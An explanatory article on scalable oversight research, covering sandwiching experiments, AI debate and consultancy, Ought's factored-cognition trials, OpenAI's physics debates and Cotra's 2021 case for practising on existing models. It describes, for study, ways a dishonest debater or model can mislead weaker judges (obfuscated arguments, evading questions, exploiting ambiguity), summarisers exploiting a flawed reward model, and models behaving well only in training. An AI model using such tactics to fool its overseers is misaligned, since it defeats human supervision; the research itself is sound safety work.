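# Running scalable oversight experiments now or waiting for more capable models

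## What a sandwiching experiment is and why its timing is disputed

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably when they know or can do more than the people supervising them. The phrase has shifted slightly in meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for making good use of scarce human supervision while training a model. By 2022 the concern had moved from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considered systems that might be better than their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

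Methods for overseeing a model that knows more than any available person are hard to test, because nobody can check whether the overseer was right to believe the model. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this problem, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task where the model knows more than the overseer but less than some expert. The overseer works without the expert's help, and the expert then assesses how the overseer did. Researchers have disagreed since then about when such experiments are worth running. Some would run them on whatever models they have, while others expect to learn little until models come close to expert level.

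### A layperson supervises health advice

Suppose a company wants a language model to give sound health advice, and hires people without medical training to score or rank its answers. The standard way to use such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the raters cannot tell true from false, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

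Lay raters of medical answers seem to be in roughly that position. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from an online medical forum, generated an answer to each with a language model, and asked four physicians to grade them. The physicians' grades put 44% of the answers in the low-accuracy class. The researchers then showed a selection of answers to 300 members of the public over three experiments. Participants' guesses about whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer were about as accurate as chance, and they found the low-accuracy machine answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but a reward model trained on them would presumably have scored a bad answer about as highly as a doctor's.

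A more knowledgeable model does not remove the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios whose answers doctors had already agreed on. Working alone, the three language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group using web searches or their own knowledge did better. Part of the gap arose because users left out symptoms, but users were also poor at judging the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested in conversation, 34.0% were correct, and this rose only to 38.7% among the conditions users finally wrote down.

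### The three roles and the two loops

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) opens with the example of health advice. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would. But when asked for advice, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra calls such a model "narrowly superhuman", meaning that it can outperform some reference group of people at a particular task. She was mainly interested in fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, where no simple automatic score captures what people want, unlike in Go, where the rules determine who won.

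Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, described the idea as a protocol with three parties. The overseers understand the task and try honestly to do it, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of the knowledge and skill required but does not reliably use them. The experts have the knowledge and skill and also try honestly to do the task. In the health case, the overseers are laypeople, the model is a language model, and the experts are clinicians.

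The design depends on the overseers getting no help from the experts until the final check. They may question the model, reword their prompts, compare its answers or retrain it, but they may not ask a clinician or open a medical textbook, which is expert help in written form. Overseers who could look up the answer would no longer be in the position of someone supervising a system that knows more than anyone.

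Work then proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the overseers try to align the model, which means getting it to apply what it knows to the task they have set. They might ask it each health question in many different wordings and accept only advice that stays the same and comes with reasonable grounds. They look at the results, change their approach and try again until they are convinced that the model advises well, without being told whether they are right. The experiment also tests their decision to stop, because stopping too soon, and confidently, is the kind of failure that would matter in real use.

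In the outer loop, the clinicians grade the advice, ideally against that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. The researchers use the grades to revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. After enough rounds, they can say whether any version of the method is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. They want a method that overseers can apply correctly at the first attempt without any grades, because nobody could grade a system that is better than every expert.

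Few experiments have carried out the whole protocol. Researchers often choose a testbed, a task with known answers, and use the answer key in place of live experts. They may let the overseers talk to a finished model without retraining it. Sometimes the overseer is a weaker model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) centres its description of the field on this arrangement.

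### The lower and upper thresholds

A standard sandwiching experiment needs a model that has passed the lower threshold, where it does better on a task than the unaided overseer, but not the upper threshold, where it does better than the expert.

Below the lower threshold, an overseer does best by mostly ignoring the model. The model may occasionally supply a useful fact, but the overseer gets little practice at the hard part, which is deciding whether to trust an answer that he or she could not have produced. Above the upper threshold, the final check by experts no longer works. Suppose clinicians disagree with a diagnosis that a layperson reached with the model's help. Either the model misled the layperson, or the layperson learned something from it that the clinicians had missed, and no one can tell which from the clinicians' grades. Cotra anticipated this problem, using the example of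 a model that picks stocks better than any human analyst. One of her suggested substitutes for the missing expert was hindsight, which in this case means waiting to see which stocks went up.

The thresholds depend on the task and the groups of people being compared, so a model can pass them on one task before it does on another. Besides naming conditions, participants in the study by Bean and colleagues had to choose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and the participants about 43%, with the doctors' agreed choice counted as correct by definition. The models therefore fell between the laypeople and the doctors on this task, as a sandwiching experiment requires. On complex diagnostic cases, however, an AI tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians in a study reported in October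 2026 by Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*. Those physicians could not serve as the more capable experts in a sandwiching experiment on that tool, though researchers could still grade its answers against confirmed diagnoses.

The position of a threshold also depends partly on how the model is prompted. The model that Bowman and colleagues tested on exam questions in 2022 only tied with unaided people when asked directly, but beat them when prompted to reason first.

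### Measuring how much of the gap a method closes

The usual way to score a sandwiching experiment is to ask what share of the distance between the unaided overseer and the expert the method covered:

gap recovered = (assisted overseer − unaided overseer) / (expert − unaided overseer)

On a hypothetical test of 100 health questions, laypeople alone get 50 right and clinicians get 90. With the model and some oversight method, the laypeople get 70. The fraction of the gap recovered is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the assisted laypeople matched the clinicians. If the model's output led them to abandon correct answers and their score fell to 45, the value would be −0.125.

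This number can overstate how well laypeople oversee the model. If the model alone gets 65 right, a layperson who copied all its answers would recover 0.375 of the gap without overseeing anything, so only five of the 20 extra correct answers in the example go beyond what copying would have given. The measure is also sensitive to small changes when the gap is small. If clinicians score 90, one more correct answer adds 0.025 when laypeople start at 50 but 0.2 when they start at 85. The unaided score also has to be actually measured. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what supervisors believed before a debate, so that the debate is not credited with what they already knew.

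Burns and colleagues use a similar measure, "performance gap recovered", for weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. Their ceiling is the performance of the same strong model trained on correct answers, so a score of 1 does not show how the model compares with human experts.

### Debate and consultancy

Another common setup in this literature is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable debaters argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. For example, one might argue that a patient with a headache needs to go to a hospital tonight, and the other that the patient can wait. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a debater who misleads the judge will usually lose to an opponent who points it out. The judge's verdicts can also replace ratings of single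 answers as training labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use.

In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one expert who may be dishonest and nobody to contradict them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same situation, so the setup is less contrived than it sounds.

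### Practise now or wait

None of this is routine engineering yet. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* stated that there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. The disagreement over timing is largely about which findings from an experiment on a weaker model apply to supervising a stronger one.

Cotra and others who want to practise now think that much of what researchers learn will carry over to more capable models. Engineers in other fields learn by building prototypes, and much of the skill in oversight is mundane: choosing and training judges, wording questions, combining conflicting ratings, and writing software to speed up the work. People can start learning these skills on mediocre models. Early work may also reveal serious problems, such as a model that behaves well only during training,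 while the model is too weak to do great damage and researchers have time to study it. And if one method helps overseers of differing ability reach expert level on several tasks, there is some reason to expect it to keep working when models become slightly more capable than experts.

The argument for waiting is that experiments with weak models may reveal little about overseeing capable ones. A capable model could mislead an overseer by arguing well and choosing errors the overseer will miss, or it could help by finding and explaining such errors. A weak model does both badly, so if an oversight method fails, the model may have been too weak to help, and if the method succeeds, the model's lies may have been easy to spot. Michael and colleagues raised the first possibility when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, helped judges no more in debate than in consultancy. They suggested that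 it might not yet have reached human level at deception and argument, though they still favoured starting work on AI debaters. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recommended debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter". Burns and colleagues add that the mistakes of today's weak models may differ in kind from those people will make when they supervise superhuman ones. While waiting for better models, researchers can still run experiments in which a skilled person plays the capable adviser, as some had begun to do by 2018.

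## Experiments with people in place of AI, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when programs were still far worse than people at open-ended conversation. The method was meant for two AI systems and a human judge, but they first tried it with programs that could only point at pixels, and with people playing all three parts. Over the next two years, OpenAI and Ought, another AI safety organisation, mostly used people in place of the AI systems.

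### The debate game and its first tests

Debate is meant for answers with flaws that a human rater would never notice. A second system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism might be wrong, and so might the reply. In a debate, the two systems keep responding to each other until they reach a point the judge can settle without help.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer. The judge has heard only one of many possible lines of argument, but Alice would presumably have used a better objection to Bali if she had one. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end.

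They supported this with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They treated the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that it stays reasonably fast as questions get longer. With a single adviser, such a judge can settle problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

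For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice is lying, she always loses, provided that Bob can tell at every step which half contains an error. This condition became important in OpenAI's later experiments.

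For the test with programs, the researchers created an artificial gap between the judge and the debaters by hiding information from the judge. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained a small neural network as the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters who could see the whole digit then took turns revealing pixels, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the debater making the false claim could pick misleading ones. When the judge chose between the two claims, its accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

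Some of that rise came from the new format, since the judge now chose between two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong ones. The judge was then right 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than with random pixels. The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. They were not trained, so the test could not show whether training would produce honest debaters.

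The human version used a photograph of a cat or a dog, which only the debaters could see. Each could talk freely, draw rectangles and reveal one pixel. If the honest debater pointed out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, and the honest debater would reply that grass would also show green above or below. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once people knew how to play. OpenAI released a web version for others to try.

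### The argument for human debaters

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made the general case for not waiting. Whether debate works depends partly on how trained systems behave and on how well people judge arguments. Researchers can study people's judgement without AI by having two people debate in front of a human judge. Irving and Askell expected human judges to stay much the same as the algorithms changed. They suspected that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the biases of those below it. Nobody knew which side of that threshold most people were on.

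For a test question to be useful, they wrote, the experimenters must know the answer, the judge must not, and a false answer must be plausible. The judge needs some facts to check, but neither debater should be able to write out a complete proof within the word limit. They also worried that human debaters would give clues that a machine would not. In the photograph game, a judge could ask both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would probably falter, but a program might not.

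Because of such clues, failures in human debates are easier to interpret than successes. Honest debaters may keep winning only because people are poor or reluctant liars, but if a human liar can fool the judge, a more capable AI system presumably can too. Irving and Askell similarly argued that a negative result might be more trustworthy than a positive one and would leave more time to try something else.

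The researchers acknowledged that their own trials with experts were only anecdotes, but one failure was instructive. Two debaters argued about whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson in the room misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers could solve a certain logic problem, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout. All the judges, including those who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater.

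### Ought's experiments on splitting up a problem

Ought was testing a related method, iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, delegates those and combines the answers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants. A model could learn to imitate the people doing these small tasks. The method depends on whether hard problems can be split into pieces that someone can solve without knowing the whole problem.

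The first of two experiments ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone who had not seen them. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. The longest chain, with 41 players, never found a one-line bug, probably because ten minutes was too short to both understand the program and search it. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for primes.

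These results are hard to interpret. Fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer, so each got at most 50 minutes of work. In a discussion of the results, Goldhaber said the problems, the teams or the software might have been to blame, and that there was little to conclude about the larger question.

The second experiment used a tree of sub-questions instead of a chain. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, each backed by short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, covering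 49 arguments at three levels of detail.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the most detailed trees, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. This result is weak because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Another rule gave 55%. Judges who saw only the claim also scored 55% when Ought fitted a rule to their answers. Trees without subclaims reached 65%, which is too close to 69% to show that adding subclaims helped.

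One mistake was accepting the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the second expert could use only quotations, and no short quotation showed this. Under one rule, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. This is a problem for any method that shows each judge only a small part of an argument, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

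### OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people who understood a physics problem, in front of a judge who did not. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's first plan, which was to show transcripts to many online workers and look for a statistical improvement over judging without a debate. The workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates did not work reliably even when these judges spent about an hour on them.

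The team then set a stricter target, requiring judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. (*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) reports that judges were right 84% of the time in later experiments at New York University, in which student debaters argued about short stories.) Debate is supposed to give honesty a systematic advantage, so a small average improvement would not have been enough. The high target also let the team work quickly, because a few failed debates were enough to reveal a problem. They would describe it, change the rules and try again.

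One problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or changing the subject. The team responded by making both sides list their claims and objections, then devoting the next round to one disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest claim.

This format made ambiguity more damaging. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but its displacement does not change. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets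 a debater question a copy of the opponent taken when the original statement was made. The copy does not know how the debate continued. Because people cannot be copied as programs can, the team had debaters agree to go back and replay a round after an unexpected answer. The team also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

Barnes ran into a more serious problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

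Barnes and Christiano describe the general case in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater makes a long argument with a few fatal errors. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be the product of two primes, though nobody had found them. With one small repair to their version, the debate goes like this:

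1. The question is whether RSA-2048 has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says yes, citing a standard test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test works.
2. The dishonest debater says no. If there were factors, one would have to lie below the number's square root. The dishonest debater picks a number X in that range and claims that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root. X is chosen so that either claim seems equally likely to be the false one.
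3. Exactly one of the claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies, so he or she guesses and challenges one of them.
4. The dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves. Each guess has about an even chance of being right, so after ten rounds the odds that the debate is still on the part with the error are about 1 in 1,000. Getting down to a range small enough to search takes roughly a thousand rounds.
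5. The judge ends up checking a small range, almost certainly finds no factor in it and sides with the dishonest debater.

If the judge distrusts any long argument that one side says contains a hidden error, the dishonest debater can discredit the honest proof in step 1 by making the same claim about it. The steps checked in the honest proof are always correct, and those checked in the dishonest argument almost always are, so the two look nearly identical to the judge.

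Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried about physics, where they could build similar arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, they chose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong, then repeated the process. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out for comparison had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

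The theoretical case for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without this assumption, judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to check for even a single mistake or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

### What the experiments with people could not test

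Irving and others had raised the theoretical difficulty several years earlier. The experiments showed that people could often exploit it in ordinary language, on questions from a popular physics book. Researchers therefore used debates with only human participants to find a practical fault in a leading oversight method and begin looking for remedies. Theorists were still working on the problem in 2025, when *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a new form of debate to address it.

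The evidence consists of worked examples, with no measured failure rate. The researchers were asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, and said they had not tested this systematically. They also noted that people might not be naturally good at constructing such arguments, in which case a trained model could be better at it.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that two AI systems trained to debate might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then start lying again. Experiments with human debaters, who were told to lie or tell the truth, could not show whether training would cause this, or whether a model would discover obfuscated arguments without being taught them. Barnes and Christiano were also becoming interested in how far people could trust what a model had learned from data when no step-by-step argument could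 justify it. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better for investigating this than more experiments with people.

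## The 2021 case for practising on existing models

By 2021, language models had begun to provide information that many people didn't have, so researchers could use a model instead of a person as the capable adviser in some oversight experiments. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best health advice and tell that they had got it.

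Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some existing models could do better than some groups of people at useful fuzzy tasks, but don't do so when simply asked.
2. Helping such a group to draw out that ability, and to know when it has succeeded, is a small version of the problem people will face with models that outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything.
3. Practice on the small version makes success on the large one more likely.
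4. Other kinds of safety research don't offer the same practice.

Cotra concluded that researchers should start with the models they had. She had no measurements of how good GPT-3's health advice could be, only intuition and some suggestive responses to prompts. She was much more confident that existing models could provide scaled-down versions of the long-term problem than she was about any particular list of projects. The opportunity was new. She wrote that until about 2019 researchers had no access to models that could beat people at fuzzy tasks, and that they had largely formed their research agendas by then.

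### The project recipe

A project begins with a task such as summarising, answering questions or writing stories, and some evidence that a current model could do it much better than a reference group of people. Cotra suggested using workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, as the reference group. The researchers then look for a training procedure that lets those workers teach the model to do the task better than the workers could, and ideally better than they could recognise without help.

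The procedure must not depend on researchers' knowledge of the subject that wouldn't carry over to other subjects. For example, if a doctor on the team wrote the raters a checklist of symptoms, the health advice might improve, but nobody would have learned how to supervise a model that gives legal advice.

Next, the researchers argue or demonstrate that people would not have to do much more work if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. Finally, they study the trained model's behaviour and try to remove anything bad they find, such as lying.

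Whether a project counts is a matter of degree. The less obvious it is how to align the model, the better the project. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, makes moves that top players might not recognise as good, but it is a poor case because the result of each game provides all the training signal it needs. Cotra thought self-driving cars were mostly a poor case for a similar reason, since simple measures such as the distance to other cars and the smoothness of acceleration would probably be enough to train a good driver.

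Cotra wanted researchers to take an existing generative model, preferably one with well over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and train it further using human feedback. Building a bigger model, such as GPT-4, would not count, because that adds ability without showing how to draw out the ability already there. The finished model should be useful enough for engineers to turn into a product, mainly as a sign that the researchers had picked a hard enough problem.

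### The nearest existing example

Cotra knew of no paper that followed the whole recipe. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), by a team Paul Christiano led at OpenAI, followed an easier version. It used posts from Reddit, where people often add their own short summary under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

The team first trained language models to imitate these summaries. They then applied RLHF, hiring people to read a post and choose the better of two summaries. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

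People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after correcting for length, people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries, although its feedback came entirely from Reddit posts.

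In an earlier project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time, Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into working with the raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether raters agreed with them. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The training data took thousands of hours of rating, which left no budget to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries as a baseline. The team therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from using comparisons and how much from spending so much skilled labour on the data.

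The reward model had faults that training could exploit. When raters edited a summary to make it better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. In a separate test with an earlier reward model, the team varied how strongly they trained the summariser to raise its score. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. To counter this, the team penalised the summariser for straying too far from the model that had only learned to imitate.

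Cotra considered this a small part of the search for bad behaviour. She also thought the method was general enough that it might work on much harder tasks, especially if people split them into parts, though the team had not tested this.

The experiment was a limited test of oversight. The model wrote better summaries than the human writers had, but the raters could still read each post and judge the summaries for themselves. They also agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which left almost no gap between overseer and expert for an oversight method to close. In the discussion of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra said that no published work had yet produced a model that outperformed both its raters' demonstrations and their judgement. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to move on to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate,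 perhaps by training other models to help people evaluate them.

### Three proposals for sandwiching

Cotra proposed sandwiching as the next step after the summarisation work. In each of her three examples, experts first train a model, and people who know much less then try to train one that does equally well.

- **Coding.** Software engineers demonstrate and rate short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot program, or could not solve the puzzles, then try to match the result.
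- **Specialist questions.** Experts in a field such as economics or physics train a model to write long answers to questions about it. The second group knows very little about the field.
- **Translation.** People fluent in English and French train a translator. The second group is fluent in one of the languages and barely knows the other, or has only a dictionary.

The expert-trained model's performance is the target for the second attempt. It also shows that a model of this kind can do the task, so if the second attempt falls short, the supervision is probably the cause. When a commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* insisted that the second attempt use no expert data, Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed this more.

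She expected the less knowledgeable group to need several kinds of help. Other models could explain technical terms, or find and summarise relevant papers. The group could divide a problem among many people, as Ought had tried to do without AI. Researchers could train the model to explain its work in terms the overseers understand, and could find better ways to train the overseers and filter out their mistakes. Lample and colleagues had already set a partial precedent for translation in 2018, though they used no human feedback.

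Cotra warned that these projects might not yet be possible, because models might still be too weak to give raters meaningful help, take part in debates or produce work beyond what raters could judge. In that case, she wanted researchers to continue with projects like the summarisation study and watch for a chance to go further, which she thought might come within a couple of years. Her case for starting immediately therefore did not depend on sandwiching, although it became the best-known part of her proposal. She thought researchers could still learn plenty about ordinary human feedback from models that did better than human demonstrations but whose work people could still judge.

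### How practice was supposed to help

Cotra described three ways the work could reduce the risk from advanced AI, besides giving researchers a chance to see dangerous behaviour while models were still weak.

One possible benefit of practising on existing models was practical know-how and infrastructure. This would matter only if two things were true. First, people would eventually have to align powerful models partly by training them on human demonstrations or feedback, using machine-learning tools to improve on unaided judgement. Cotra thought this likely. Second, the details of collecting feedback would have to make a real difference. The summarisation study gave some reason to think they do, since its team had changed how it managed raters after an earlier project went wrong. Cotra conceded that most of this infrastructure would get built anyway, so the benefit would come from having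 it sooner or having a better version, which matters most if powerful AI arrives soon. She guessed that without Christiano, a feedback study of similar scale and quality might have taken another year or so to appear.

A second benefit was more helpful models at each later stage. If researchers keep bringing out what models can do on fuzzy tasks, people will have better forecasts, policy advice and research assistance when the next generation arrives, and some of that assistance could go into alignment research. Otherwise, AI may mostly help people who pursue things that are easy to measure, such as clicks or money. The benefit depends on models having much useful ability that ordinary training leaves unused, and on developers adopting the methods that bring it out. It also depends on the advice being trustworthy, which the oversight methods are supposed to ensure.

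In a more speculative version of this point, Cotra argued that steady practice would make a sudden jump in models' apparent usefulness less likely. If nobody tried to make models useful for some important set of fuzzy tasks, someone might later work out how, and the models would seem to go from nearly useless to extraordinarily useful. She doubted that a strong version of this would happen, because people usually take such large opportunities sooner.

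Finally, the work might uncover or test a lasting solution. Researchers could test proposals such as iterated amplification on real models, see which parts fail and suggest changes. They might also discover a solution that theorists had missed. Theorists were mostly looking for a method that would work even if a model always generalised from its training in the worst possible way. Cotra thought that such a method might not exist, but that there might be one suited to the way models actually learn. Experiments on existing models could help find it only if much more capable models learn and generalise in similar enough ways, which people who preferred to wait doubted.

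Some people had told Cotra that testing solutions accounted for nearly all the value of the work, because the other benefits would come about anyway. She replied that all three benefits would probably come about anyway, and that researchers could speed up or improve each one. She estimated that testing long-term solutions made up between a third and three quarters of the value, which leaves between a quarter and two thirds for know-how and more helpful models. This is a rough personal estimate, but it affects how much weight the objection about weak models should carry. Someone who thinks lessons from weak models won't carry over has a strong reason to discount tests of solutions and some reason to discount know-how. The benefit of having more helpful models in the meantime would mostly remain.

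### Why not theory, toy environments or robustness

Cotra supported the other main kinds of safety research, but thought that practising something close to the eventual task had advantages over each.

Pen-and-paper theory, such as Christiano's later work and that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is often vague and hard to make progress on without an unusual kind of inspiration. Funders and other researchers also find it hard to tell whether a paper is an advance. Experiments with measurable results are easier to judge, and might also persuade machine-learning researchers who have little patience for abstract arguments.

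Researchers who use toy environments build simple games in which a program shows an alignment problem, such as tampering with its own reward, and then fix the problem there. Cotra thought solutions found with large models were more likely than solutions from these games to work on more capable models. Large models are unwieldy, and researchers who work with them have to deal with messy details that a small game leaves out.

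Mainstream work on robustness (making models reliable) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them) often uses fairly large models. But the researchers have many different aims and don't usually focus on cases where the model knows more than its supervisor.

Perhaps the most important advantage for Cotra was that the field could grow. Each new model would bring new tasks to practise on, so the work could take up a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%. Much of it would be software engineering, managing contractors and common-sense problem-solving. She thought a capable software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and contribute under an experienced lead researcher. This is a good argument for building up the field early, since training people takes time whatever the models can do, but it doesn't show that their experiments will be informative.

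### The funding call

When Cotra published her post, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had not decided whether to fund such work and was not accepting applications for it. Cotra wrote that discussion of her post would inform the decision. In August 2021, Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead published a draft call for proposals in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy’s AI alignment RFP* and described it as an experiment. The final version, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, appeared in October and offered up to $1 million per project over up to two years. Better human feedback was one of its four research directions, alongside measuring risks, interpretability and truthful AI.

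In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra asked how people who don't know a foreign language could train a translator, and how people unfamiliar with economics or computer science could train a model to explain it accurately. She was especially interested in projects that trained GPT-3 or a similar model further, and in using non-expert raters for law, medicine, programming and physics. She also included helper models, smaller sub-questions and better quality control, which had appeared in the March post.

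Some of the suggestions were new. In one, raters would judge a model's work after a minute, ten minutes or an hour of thought. Researchers would train the model on those ratings, then test whether it also satisfied raters who had spent five hours. The same people could serve as overseers and, given more time, as something like experts. Another would reward a model for making money in a negotiation game while raters tried to discourage lying they could not always detect.

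The call very probably grew out of the post. Cotra wrote both within about seven months, with the same employer and many of the same projects in mind. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the call, Rohin Shah introduced its subject as one she had analysed in the earlier post. Cotra did not mention the post in the call, however, and linked instead to the summarisation study, debate and amplification.

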